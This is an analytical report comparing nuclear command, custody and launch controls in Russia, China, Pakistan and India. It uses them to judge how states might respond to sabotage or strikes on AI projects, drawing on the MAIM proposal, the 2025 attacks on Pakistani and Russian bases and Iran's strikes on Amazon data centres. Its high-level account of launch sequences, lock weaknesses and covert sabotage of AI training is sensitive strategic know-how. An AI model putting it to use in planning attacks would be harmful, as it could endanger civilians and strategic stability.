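Pakistani opinion now seems to recognise the limits of nuclear weapons. *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (Tasleem, 2026) argues that they neither prevented the Indian strikes nor offered a way to end them. Tasleem adds that they made retaliation harder, because India might have mistaken a conventional missile for the start of a nuclear attack. Pakistan fired its missiles despite that risk and has since set up an Army Rocket Force Command, which Tasleem sees as part of a shift towards conventional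 strength. A state with better conventional missiles can respond to an attack on its bases without involving its nuclear warheads, but the other side would still not know what each missile was carrying.

### Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars and bombers

In May 2024 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, attacked two of the radar stations Russia uses to detect a nuclear attack. Drones struck the station at Armavir, in southern Russia, on 22 or 23 May. Three or four days later another drone flew about 930 miles to attack a radar near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan, according to Global Conflict Hub's *Map Shows Ukraine's Record-Breaking Hits on Russian Nuclear Warning Sites* (2024). Global Conflict Hub reports that the Armavir attack damaged a building housing one of the station's two radars, while the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2026) concludes that it apparently damaged both radars. The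 project's *Early warning* table lists Armavir and Orsk as operational in 2026, so any damage was probably temporary.

A year later, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russia's bombers in an operation called Spiderweb. Its security service launched 117 drones from containers placed close to four Russian air bases. CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* reported President Volodymyr Zelensky's claim that they had damaged or destroyed 34 per cent of Russia's cruise-missile bombers. Ukrainian government sources then said the drones had hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13. The security service put the damage at about $7 billion, but the Kyiv Independent said in *Ukraine struck fewer Russian bombers during Operation Spiderweb than estimated* that it could not verify the figure.

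Outside estimates of aircraft destroyed are closer to the lower Ukrainian figure. RBC-Ukraine reports that two American officials told Reuters the drones had destroyed about ten aircraft, and that Zelensky had described about half of the 41 as beyond repair. RUSI's *How Ukraine pulled off an audacious attack deep inside Russia* (2025) reports that Justin Bronk, an air power specialist, counted 12 destroyed bombers (eight Tu-95s and four Tu-22s) in the available imagery. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* found 15 destroyed aircraft of various types in satellite images and up to 23 in drone footage.

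Only some of these aircraft belong to Russia's intercontinental nuclear force. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2026) cites an estimate of ten destroyed Tu-95MS bombers, about a fifth of the 52 that analysts thought Russia had. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* found no evidence that Ukraine had destroyed any Tu-160, the other long-range type. Russia can't easily replace the lost bombers, since the surviving Tu-95MS aircraft probably date from the mid-1980s.

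Russia responded with conventional weapons. On 6 June it fired many missiles and drones at Kyiv and other Ukrainian cities. Its defence ministry described the strikes as a response to Ukrainian attacks, but Russia had been bombing Ukrainian cities for more than three years, so it is hard to tell how much of this was retaliation.

Read literally, the clause in Russia's doctrine on attacks that would disrupt nuclear retaliation gave Russia some room to go further, since an early-warning radar is an obvious target of that kind. But the clause depends on how much the loss matters, and Russia had at least eight other working radar stations. The loss matters even less if Podvig is right that the command system waits for nuclear explosions before launching. Russia's restraint after the Armavir strike fits his view slightly better than the view that the whole deterrent depends on prompt warning,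 but it is far from settling the question.

The bombers are a weaker case under the same clause, because losing ten aircraft did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia has about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, around 1,600 of them on land-based and submarine missiles and only about 200 at bomber bases. The 2024 clause on a mass take-off of drones did not clearly apply either, since it requires the drones to cross the Russian border and Ukraine launched these from inside Russia. That left the condition about a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity, which Putin can interpret as he likes.

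Russia may have had other reasons for restraint. The Tu-95MS also fires conventional cruise missiles, and Russia had used the four air bases to bomb Ukraine, so Moscow could treat the losses as part of the conventional war. Kristensen and colleagues think that Russian nuclear threats serve mainly to keep the United States and NATO from intervening. Using a nuclear weapon could have provoked such an intervention.

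Russia widened its nuclear doctrine in November 2024, after the radar attacks. Kristensen and colleagues link the change more generally to the nuclear tensions surrounding the war, and say it is unclear whether the military changed its actual plans. In December 2024 Putin said that non-strategic nuclear forces should stay on constant alert, but by spring 2026 the same analysts had seen no indication that Russia was mating warheads with non-strategic launchers in normal circumstances. As far as outsiders can tell, any effect of the attacks was more on Russia's declared policy than on its custody arrangements.

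There is also no evidence that anyone in Moscow asked for a nuclear launch and met resistance. Kristensen and colleagues write that an order from Putin needs a second signature, from either the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff. Their claim is firmer than Podvig's and is based on a single scholar's work. Even if they are right, the rule could have affected the outcome only if Putin had wanted to use a nuclear weapon.

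The attacks on the Armavir and Orsk radars may have mattered more for the risk of a false alarm. While a radar is out of action, duty officers have one less way to check a satellite alarm for that sector. They may also be more likely to believe a warning just after an attack on the warning system. No false alarm is known to have followed these attacks.

### A short record without a fight for survival

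These episodes involve three victims, including Pakistan twice, and the attackers had little in common. The Soviet Union could have destroyed most of China's arsenal in 1969. India can answer a nuclear strike with its own nuclear weapons. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons but is supported by states that do. Fear of retaliation may explain Pakistan's restraint towards India, but it does not explain Russia's restraint towards Ukraine well. A general rule based on these cases about how nuclear-armed states respond would hide the differences that a rival most needs to know about.

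No leader in these cases clearly believed that the nation's survival was at stake. Mao and Lin came closest, since they expected a nuclear attack within days, but the attack never came, and their strategy assumed that China would outlast one and fight on. Pakistan temporarily lost the use of some runways, and Russia kept nearly all of its nuclear missiles. A government that thought it was about to lose its whole deterrent or its capital might behave quite differently, but these cases cannot show whether it would.

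The record may also be missing the most important events. Outsiders know about Lin's order to the Second Artillery, the aide's warning and the mistake over the DF-3 largely because Lin's secretary published a memoir twenty years later. If an officer in Rawalpindi or Moscow drafted a similar order in 2025, and a superior insisted on adding a few limiting words, outsiders might not learn of it for just as long.

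## What the brakes share and where they differ

Neither Pakistan nor Russia used a nuclear weapon when attacked in 2025, but Russia could have fired one much sooner. When India struck its air bases in May, Pakistan would probably have had to assemble a weapon and fit it to a missile first. Russia already had most of its deployed strategic warheads on missiles when Ukraine attacked its bombers three weeks later.

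| | Russia | China | Pakistan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main brake | Codes, and a launch system that stays disconnected until the preliminary command | Storage of most warheads away from missiles | Storage away from missiles, reportedly in parts, plus code locks | Historically, division of each warhead between two civilian agencies |
| Who must consent | The president, and probably the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff | The Central Military Commission, and apparently the Politburo Standing Committee | The National Command Authority | The Political Council, under the prime minister |
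| Who holds the warheads | Missile and submarine crews; the 12th Main Directorate holds those in storage | The Rocket Force's Base 67 and units at the missile bases | The Strategic Plans Division | The two agencies until at least the mid-2000s; now unclear |
| What removes the brake | The preliminary command, then the unblocking codes | An order to raise the alert and mate warheads | Assembly and dispersal, then release of the codes | Handover to the armed forces, or sealing a warhead into a canister |
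| What outsiders could observe | Mobile launchers and submarines leaving base, but little at the silos | Warhead convoys and launchers leaving garrisons | Launchers leaving garrisons, or an announced meeting of the Authority | Launchers and submarines leaving base, but not what they carry |
| Strength of evidence | Good on the Soviet sequence, weak on who must agree today | Good on storage, weak on codes and consent | Good on the formal structure, weak on locks and split storage | Fair on past custody, weak on present practice |

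Perimeter has no column because it is a reserve route for sending a launch order to the same Russian missiles, not a separate arsenal.

China, Pakistan and India all seem to rely on storage, but it protects them against different people. An Indian general planning to misuse a warhead would once have needed help from two civilian agencies. A Pakistani general would need help only from the Strategic Plans Division, which another army general runs. In China one service has both warheads and missiles, but the Communist Party has a political commissar at the depots. The commissar releases warheads only on instructions from the Central Military Commission and Politburo leaders, according to a chapter by Giles David Arceneaux and Peter Feaver in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, edited by Narang and Sagan (2022).

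### From an order to a weapon ready to fire

Suppose a foreign attack damages an important site and the country's leader orders preparations for a nuclear response. The forces start from their normal peacetime readiness.

| Step | Russia (silo missiles) | China | Pakistan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release warheads or parts from storage | Already done | Needed for most | Needed | Needed, if the older custody rules still apply |
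| Assemble the warhead | Already done | Unknown | Probably needed | Needed under the older rules |
| Fit it to the missile | Already done | Needed for most | Needed | Needed, except perhaps for missiles in canisters |
| Disperse the launcher | Not needed | Likely for mobile missiles | Likely, and essential for Nasr | Likely for mobile missiles |
| Give the order to fire | Preliminary command, then launch order | Formal launch order | Order from the Authority | Order from the Political Council |
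| Unlock the weapon | Codes from the General Staff | Unknown | Codes from the Strategic Plans Division | Disputed |
| Total time | Minutes, if the leaders agree | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A Russian president could order a strategic launch with almost no wait for physical preparation. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff could refuse, if the system really requires them to take part. The officers who transmit the codes could also refuse. Outsiders might see nothing before the launch. But a president who wanted a limited response might prefer a non-strategic weapon, which the 12th Main Directorate would have to bring out of storage. Its officers could then object, and outsiders could look for the convoy carrying the weapon.

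In China, members of the two leading bodies could object first, then the commissar at the depot and the units that move and mate the warheads. Trains and road convoys carrying warheads might be visible, though less so if China stores warheads beside its new silos. It is also unclear how early units would mate the warheads to the missiles. The official alert scheme allows preparations under a nuclear threat, but *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (Narang 2019) cites reports that Chinese units routinely practise mating and release as if China had already suffered a nuclear attack. Narang thinks the warheads might stay off the missiles even deep into a conventional war.

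Pakistan's ministers may have a real vote on nuclear use. Rehman, in *Nuclear Command and Control Systems*, writes that the National Command Authority decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority. If that rule still applies, the five civilians could formally outvote the four officers. But a prime minister's refusal might not be final. Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, reports a legal provision that let the chairman of the joint chiefs take over the Authority if civilian leaders were "incapacitated or compromised". If that provision was in the National Command Authority Act, the August 2026 amendment has passed the power to the army chief.

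The guards and technicians of the Strategic Plans Division could also refuse to release or assemble the parts. If they cooperated, much would depend on the locks, which Arceneaux and Feaver describe as probably simple devices that lock a component or block the space for the fuse. They think technical teams at the bases could bypass these locks. Satellites might show launchers leaving their garrisons, but not technicians assembling a warhead underground.

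In India, staff at the two civilian agencies could refuse to hand over their parts. Arceneaux writes that the Strategic Forces Command needs approval from the Nuclear Command Authority even to deal with these agencies. If the warheads are already in canisters, the staff no longer have that chance to refuse. According to Rehman, the prime minister can also contact the Strategic Forces Command directly once the Political Council has ordered a strike, so the advisers on the Executive Council need not be involved.

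Experts disagree about whether India could stop a unit that had a complete warhead from using it. Arceneaux wrote in 2015 that the weapons need two codes entered at the same time, and Arceneaux and Feaver still thought a code lock likely in 2022. Both accounts rely on the same 2014 book by Vipin Narang, so they count as one source. Rehman, writing in a Pakistani journal, cites a 2012 study by the Indian vice-admiral Verghese Koithara, who found that India's command authority had a "lack of confidence" in electronic controls. As an Indian officer, Koithara had little reason to invent this weakness, but his study is old.

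### Submarines

An armed submarine has completed nearly all of these steps before it leaves port, and its crew then needs only the launch order and perhaps a code. Narang writes that Russian crews normally receive codes with the order, whereas British crews have on board everything required to launch.

It is unclear which arrangement China and India use, or how often their submarines carry warheads. Narang thinks China might send its noisy submarines out only late in a war. He suggests that India may give a submarine's crew the ability to fire from the time it sails, while keeping tight control of missiles on land. If Pakistan puts nuclear weapons on its submarines, it will have a reason to send them out early, before India can gather forces to hunt them outside Pakistan's two ports. Outsiders may notice that a submarine has left port, but they cannot see what it is carrying or whether its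 crew has the codes.

### Why some states keep control and others delegate

Feaver proposed an explanation in his early 1990s article, *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*. Reliable data were so scarce that he reasoned from general principles. He called tight central control "assertive" and its opposite "delegative", and predicted which a new nuclear state would choose.

One prediction was that leaders would delegate if war looked likely and an enemy could quickly destroy the weapons or the command posts, because assembly and codes take time they might not have. The other was that leaders would delegate to officers who had stayed out of politics, but would keep the weapons under tight control where there was a history of coups.

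When Arceneaux tested this on India and Pakistan, the result was the opposite of the civil-military prediction. India had never had a coup attempt, yet its civilians kept the warheads from the armed forces. Pakistan had had several coups, yet Arceneaux classified its system as delegative. Time pressure explained little of the difference because the two countries were in such similar positions. They share a border, both had vulnerable forces, and each was weaker than a nuclear-armed neighbour (China, in India's case).

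This test damages Feaver's theory less than it seems to. The theory assumes that civilians are trying to control soldiers, but in Pakistan the army has often been the government, and a ruling army has little reason to protect the weapons from its own chief. Arceneaux also measured threat with an index of national power that includes population, steel production and energy use. It shows that India is weak beside China, but not that Pakistan has much more reason than India does to fear losing a conventional war quickly.

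Later work also changed the question to when a state gives someone the physical ability to fire, which Narang points out every state must do before it can carry out a strike. He puts Pakistan among the states that would do this early in a crisis and China among those that would wait until very late, and finds India hard to place. *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* (Arceneaux, 2021) takes the same approach and argues that leaders weigh together whether a stronger conventional enemy is nearby, how serious the domestic threats to their rule are, and how much autonomy the military has.

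By 2022 Arceneaux and Feaver were calling Pakistan's system "conditional", meaning it is centralised in peacetime but delegates early in a crisis. On this view, the original theory partly holds, because a country with a history of coups does keep tight control in peacetime, though it is expected to loosen that control when time runs short.

The same chapter compares eight nuclear powers, excluding the United States and Russia. Nuclear threats explain little, since China and India kept tight control despite facing nuclear-armed rivals. Fear of conventional defeat explains more. States that faced a severe conventional threat, including Pakistan and Cold War France, gave officers usable weapons in peacetime or planned to do so early in a crisis. Among domestic factors, a powerful military can favour delegation and fear of unrest can favour central control, and Pakistan has both. But Israel and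 apartheid South Africa kept tight control despite having influential armed forces.

Arceneaux and Feaver also find that states planning to use nuclear weapons late, such as China and India, tend to keep tight control. This finding may be partly circular, since Narang admits that scholars, himself included, have often inferred a state's command system from its nuclear strategy. With only eight cases and five possible explanations, the comparison can rule out simple theories but can't show which combination of causes is right.

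### Sagan's paradox

Sagan calls the choice between safe but exposed depots and riskier dispersal the "vulnerability-invulnerability" paradox. He worries that terrorists in Pakistan could seize weapons moved into the countryside, perhaps with help from insiders. He sees no solution, according to The Express Tribune's *South Asian nuclear safety in fallible hands*.

The paradox explains why a strong peacetime brake may not last long in a crisis. If an attack looks likely, warheads stored in a depot are vulnerable, so the government may assemble and disperse them to protect them, even if it has no intention of firing. This removes the physical separation, and if the government fears losing radio contact, it may send the codes forward too. Narang warns that Pakistan could then have ten red lines instead of one, because each brigadier with a Nasr battery might have to decide whether the state's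 survival was at stake.

An enemy could easily mistake dispersal for preparation to attack. In another chapter of Narang and Sagan's book, Christopher Clary notes that signs of dispersal may tempt an opponent to strike while the launchers are still at known bases. Khan adds that an opponent could use the deployed weapons as an excuse for a pre-emptive strike. Either danger gives the dispersing government a reason to act even sooner.

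Leaders might resist this pressure if they understood how hard it is to find every weapon. Clary recalls that UN inspectors identified 21 nuclear-related facilities in Iraq just after the 1991 Gulf War, while American targeters knew of only eight when the fighting stopped. A state can also build more storage sites than it has warheads, though every extra site needs guards. But a leader deciding whether to empty a depot can't be sure the enemy has missed it.

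Of the four countries, Pakistan probably faces the most pressure, because it is smaller than India and might have little warning. China has more territory and tunnels to hide its missiles in, and Narang thinks its leaders would rather risk being unable to retaliate than give up control early. The pressure on India depends on how many warheads it still stores separately. Russia has already fitted warheads to its main strategic missiles, so the paradox applies mostly to its stored non-strategic weapons. Even for Pakistan, early dispersal is a prediction, and there is no public evidence that it happened in May 2025.

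### Restraining leaders and restraining subordinates

Codes, guards and two-person rules restrain subordinates but not leaders. Even the restraint on subordinates is not absolute. Narang notes that experts have always understood permissive action links to delay unauthorised use rather than prevent it.

Only the physical work of preparing the weapons and the need for another person's consent slow down a leader who orders a nuclear strike. Moving warheads and mating them to delivery systems allows time to reconsider but gives nobody a veto. A consent rule can stop the order altogether if the other person is willing to refuse and the system cannot bypass them.

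Russia's main strategic missiles can be launched with little physical delay, so restraint on its president depends on a consent rule that outsiders cannot confirm. Physical delay is greater in China, but Xi leads both bodies that would have to agree. In Pakistan, it is unclear who counts as the leader, since the army chief is formally a subordinate but has most of the real power.

India's older arrangement restrained both the armed forces, who could not act without the scientists, and the prime minister, who had to wait while the scientists delivered the parts they held. A sealed missile with a reliable code lock might protect just as well against a rogue crew, but the prime minister would no longer have to wait.

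## What the brakes imply for predicting a response to AI-related strikes

A government considering an attack on a rival's AI project would want to know whether the rival might respond with nuclear weapons. The attacker may expect a mild response if the rival keeps its warheads in depots and needs several people's consent to use them, but that expectation depends on several assumptions, most of them weak.

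### The proposal to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a great power would try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. They expect states to sabotage any project that seems to be heading toward superintelligence, and hope the prospect of sabotage will discourage states from racing to build it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

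Hendrycks and colleagues' example of an escalation ladder begins with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, in which an attacker steals a model, spoils its training or makes its chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them come after that, followed by physical attacks on the same targets. At the top, the attacker hits many data centres at once or threatens things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary and prefer cyberattacks, some of which leave few traces and could do severe damage "with minimal diplomatic fallout".

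The ladder lists what an attacker might do, but the victim doesn't know where the attacker will stop. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger and want governments to explain the ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody misreads a cyberattack and escalates needlessly.

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that training an AI model is currently considered normal and legitimate, while firing missiles at data centres is not. A victim that shared this view would regard even a limited strike as plain aggression. They also cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they say left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China could therefore risk nuclear war by using a cyberattack to disable an American AI project.

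Victims would find mistaken attacks especially hard to interpret. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. They order sabotage, and China may retaliate. Chinese leaders would know that they had no secret breakthrough to stop, so they might look for another explanation. An obvious one would be that the sabotage was the start of a wider war.

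Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most of this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They regard sabotage as self-defense against the state seeking total dominance, which they consider the aggressor. They expect international norms to shift once governments understand the stakes. They add that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody could prove who was responsible.

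This is a reasonable defence of threatening sabotage, but it does little to predict how a victim would respond. It would restrain the victim's leaders only if they agreed that their own project was the provocation, and leaders under attack rarely do. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that vague threats can deter, since American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to devastating cyberattacks and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But any nuclear-armed state can make a vague threat, and one that protects a power grid could also protect a data centre.

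In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives about a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war, if China feared American superintelligence enough to attack. He reasons that the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and that the government could save face by saying it had slowed down over its own safety worries. But hawks might prevail because giving in would look weak. This is one analyst's judgement about the United States. It doesn't depend on codes or custody, and there is no good reason to apply the number to Beijing or Moscow.

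The idea has since entered the American policy debate. In September 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) described a think-tank report on preparing for possible strikes on Chinese data centres. According to the Chinese outlet Kankan News (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, who wrote the report, wanted the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence such strikes would need. Kankan News called the report highly belligerent, and its headline quoted a Chinese AI expert who attributed such talk to American anxiety. A commentary for a domestic audience is poor evidence of what the Chinese government would do. But Chinese readers have now heard of the idea, and some of them might think of it if a Chinese data centre had a serious unexplained failure.

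China is the most likely target among the four countries, since most of this debate concerns the United States and China. Russia is a less obvious target because Hendrycks and Khoja describe its AI programme as weak. They suggest that such a state might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage others because it can't otherwise compete. Russia could still be attacked in retaliation for an attack of its own, and of the four, it can use its nuclear weapons most quickly. India and Pakistan are not central to the AI race as these writers describe it, and are more useful as evidence about how storage, custody and delegation relate to restraint.

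### Attacks on data centres in the Iran war

Armed attacks on data centres have already happened. In early March 2026, Iran struck Gulf states that host American bases, in retaliation for the US-Israeli campaign against it. Amazon Web Services said that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that another had landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes these as apparently the first deliberate air strikes on data centres.

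Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran chose the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported its enemy's military and intelligence work. Amazon declined to comment. The US military uses Amazon's cloud, partly to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence functions, but Kahn found no public information on whether the attacks had interrupted any military work.

The damage was lasting. A second group of data centres in Bahrain failed in April, taking Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that in September the company gave up on recovering data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, some using backups. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles, according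 to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). If so, the missiles probably hit a site that had been out of service for months.

These strikes don't show that nuclear-armed states tolerate attacks on their data centres. The buildings belonged to an American company, but they stood in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States was also already at war with Iran, so nobody can separate its response to the strikes from the rest of its campaign. A Chinese strike on a data centre in Virginia, or an American one on a data centre in Inner Mongolia, would be very different because it would hit a nuclear-armed state's own territory.

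The war is better evidence of how a state may retaliate without nuclear weapons. Under heavy attack, Iran retaliated partly by damaging the computing infrastructure of its enemy's largest companies in third countries. The Tasnim news agency listed further potential targets, including the Gulf offices of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as noted in Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*. China has far better missiles than Iran and could do the same on a much larger scale.

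### From "hard to use" to "restrained"

The attacker's hopeful argument, put in full, goes like this:

1. The rival's nuclear weapons are hard to use.
2. They will still be hard to use after the attack.
3. Leaders who find their nuclear weapons hard to use will be less inclined to use them.
4. If the rival does not use nuclear weapons, its response will be restrained.

It also takes for granted that the rival will recognise an attack on an AI project for what it is.

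The claim that the weapons are hard to use is roughly right for most Chinese warheads but wrong for Russia's silo-based missiles. A few Chinese weapons may also be ready at any given time, and an attacker that considered only the warheads in storage would overlook them.

An attack on an important site might lead a government to order a nuclear alert or move warheads out of its depots. China's only known nuclear alert, in 1969, came when its leaders merely expected an attack. Such an order would soon remove much of the difficulty of using the weapons, so the difficulty that reassured the attacker may not last beyond the day of the attack.

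An attack on AI could also weaken China's practice of storing warheads separately from missiles, and the effect could last for years even if China never seriously considered a nuclear response. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that advanced AI might one day find every mobile missile launcher or reveal submarines at sea. If China lost its best AI project while the attacker kept working on its own, Chinese leaders could fear that within a few years the attacker would be able to locate their launchers and depots, and that China would have no comparable system to help hide them. They might then decide to keep more warheads on missiles permanently.

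The weakest step in the argument is the inference that leaders would be unwilling to order a nuclear response because it would be difficult. Use controls affect how fast a government can act and how many people have a chance to object, but not how much its leaders care about what they have lost. How much they care depends on what they think the AI project was for. If they saw it as one of many promising technologies, its loss would be expensive but tolerable. If they believed, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, that sole possession of superintelligence could let one state dominate all others, they might see the attack as a threat to the country's survival.

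Chinese leaders might take the calmer view. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. But AI has advanced very quickly, so that scepticism may not last.

The damage also matters less to a victim that can recover from it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on Cold War developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry to argue that the United States should make its AI industry resilient. A state that could ride out an attack on its data centres would have less reason to hit back at once, much as a state with well-hidden missiles can wait before retaliating. Hendrycks and colleagues would rather states agreed not to harden their data centres, because the threat of sabotage cannot deter a project that is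 safe from it. This keeps the threat credible but leaves a victim with more to lose. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours resilience, combined with mutual restraint and assurances instead of threats of preventive war.

Leaders have strong reasons not to answer an AI-related strike with nuclear weapons, but these have little to do with custody. A nuclear strike would not bring back the data centre, and the country that launched it could lose its own cities in retaliation. Those reasons apply to Russia, whose missiles are ready to launch, as much as to China.

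The argument is stronger if storage is treated as a sign of caution, but it still fails as a general rule. A government may keep its warheads in storage because it is cautious and does not expect to need them quickly, and it may show the same caution after an attack on a data centre. This is plausible for China, which also promises never to use nuclear weapons first and has long put strict control ahead of readiness. But Pakistan also seems to store its warheads separately, and it reserves the right to use them first. India may have begun to put warheads on missiles without changing its published doctrine, so an observer who infers its intentions from storage could be relying on a practice that has already ended.

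Finally, a response without nuclear weapons can still be severe. Firing a conventional cruise missile or attacking a power grid doesn't require an unblocking code. In 2025, Pakistan and Russia both used conventional weapons to retaliate for attacks on strategic bases, and Russia struck Ukrainian cities. Slow nuclear forces might even encourage a quick conventional response, because leaders who want to show their public that they have retaliated won't wait for a convoy to bring warheads from a depot.

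RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* suggests that retaliation in kind is also likely. It models the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. Played once, the game ends in mutual sabotage. The possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry even less stable. This simple model leaves out most of what leaders would consider, including nuclear weapons, but it reflects the fact that the attacker also has AI projects to lose.

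A conventional exchange could also lead to the nuclear crisis the attacker hoped to avoid. Each round would bring more targets within range and give both sides more reason to disperse their forces. An attacker could correctly predict a non-nuclear first response and still be badly wrong about how the conflict would end.

### When an AI target is also a command target

The attacker's argument is weakest if the victim mistakes the strike for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. An enemy planning to destroy those forces would probably begin by cutting the country's communications and blinding its sensors. If a strike on an AI project happened to do the same, the victim's leaders could reasonably fear that missiles were next.

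How likely this is depends on what AI projects share with nuclear command systems, and very little about that is public. In the United States, commercial and military computing increasingly overlap. Kahn writes that two large Pentagon programmes for cloud computing and battlefield command use the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. This is evidence about military networks in general, not about the systems that carry nuclear orders. Outsiders have even less evidence about Russia and China.

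AI data centres could overlap with military command and warning systems in several ways. A military command might run some of its software in a data centre that also trains AI models. A data centre and a command post might draw power from the same substation or send data through the same cables. An early-warning centre might use AI hosted elsewhere to tell real missile launches from false alarms, and would have to work without it if the host site were struck.

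Delaney points out that engineers can keep nuclear command systems entirely separate from outside networks (an air gap). That would stop malicious code from spreading from a data centre to a launch network, but it would not help if the attack cut a shared cable or shut down the power station. A well-designed command post would have its own generators and backup links for such cases. Both Russia and China have invested in backup channels, so a complete loss of command over their nuclear forces is unlikely, though a partial failure that alarms people is much easier to imagine.

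An attacker might not foresee the overlap, because its planners could study a data centre's cooling system in detail without learning who else depended on the local grid. The victim's officers might not recognise it immediately either. They would see several links fail within minutes of an attack and would have to report to their leaders before engineers had traced the fault.

Storing warheads separately from missiles reassures the attacker but can increase the pressure on the victim to act. Because depots are exposed, a Chinese leader who suspected a disarming attack would have more reason to move warheads out of them than a Russian leader, whose missiles are already armed, would have to do anything. Separate storage is the safest arrangement in peacetime, but it may therefore produce the most visible reaction when a leader wrongly fears an attack.

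Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres in remote areas, so that an attack would not endanger cities. They take the idea from the Cold War practice of putting missile silos far from major population centres. The advice makes sense for protecting civilians, but governments also build missile bases on empty land. If a government put a data centre in the same desert as its silos, officers watching a missile approach might not be able to tell whether it was aimed at the data centre or the silos.

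### Covert sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, which helps hide sabotage. If an intruder covertly spoiled the training of a Chinese model, its designers might not suspect an attack when the model turned out worse than they expected, in which case the government wouldn't know there was an attack to respond to.

If investigators found the intruder months later, Chinese leaders would have time to think. They could arrest insiders, replace equipment, complain in private or sabotage an American project in return. They could also say nothing, which is much easier when the public doesn't know about the attack. Nobody would have an obvious reason to propose a nuclear alert, so the controls on nuclear weapons would hardly matter. The same is true of Russia, even though its missiles are ready to fire.

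Secrecy has a drawback for the attacker, though. Hendrycks and Khoja want early acts of sabotage to signal that a rival has crossed a line. A failure that looks like a software bug sends no such signal, and sabotage that nobody can trace may be blamed on the wrong country. If Russia sabotaged a Chinese project to avoid falling further behind, China might well suspect the United States.

Covert sabotage would become much more dangerous if investigators found the same intruder in a military network. Leaders would then have to consider whether the attacker had been preparing to disable their nuclear command system, and they could not easily rule that out.

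### A cyberattack on shared networks

Suppose an attacker shuts down the power plant that supplies a large data centre, and some military communications fail at the same time.

Russian officers would see broken communication links but no missiles. If Podvig is right, the launch sequence would still not proceed until there were nuclear explosions. But frightened leaders might send the preliminary command or authorise the Perimeter reserve post, and people outside Russia would probably not see them do it. The clause on critical sites in Russia's published doctrine could give these leaders a justification.

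China would move more slowly, because the Central Military Commission would have to get an alert order through a damaged network before units could fetch any warheads. Engineers might find the cause of the failure in that time, and a member of the Commission might advise waiting. But leaders who thought they were losing contact with their forces could give the order while they were still able to. China's tight central control makes this temptation stronger, because its commanders apparently have no authority to act if Beijing can't reach them.

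If warheads started to leave the depots, the attacker would have to decide, probably with incomplete intelligence, whether to reassure China or attack again before the launchers dispersed.

The victim would want to know who was responsible before doing anything drastic. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran an exercise four times in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during an AI crisis. One of the players' main needs in choosing a response was to work out who was behind a cyberattack. This suggests that the need to identify the attacker would usefully delay a drastic response, at least among American players in an exercise with no lives at risk. An attacker that hides its identity may prolong the delay, but it also gives up the chance to explain that the data centre was its only target.

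The timing of the attack also matters. In *Red Kraken*, a 2026 CSIS game, an AI agent playing Beijing attacked American logistics networks and AI-enabled software during a crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders would do, but the scenario is plausible, because a state that attacks AI systems in a crisis will probably attack other things too. A victim that lost its AI software and its military supply network on the same day would be right to treat the two losses as parts of one campaign.

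### A missile strike on a data centre

A missile strike leaves less doubt about what happened and usually about who did it. It may also kill researchers, and the government can't pretend it didn't happen. The quiet retreat that Delaney thinks possible would be much harder to arrange after a public attack that killed people.

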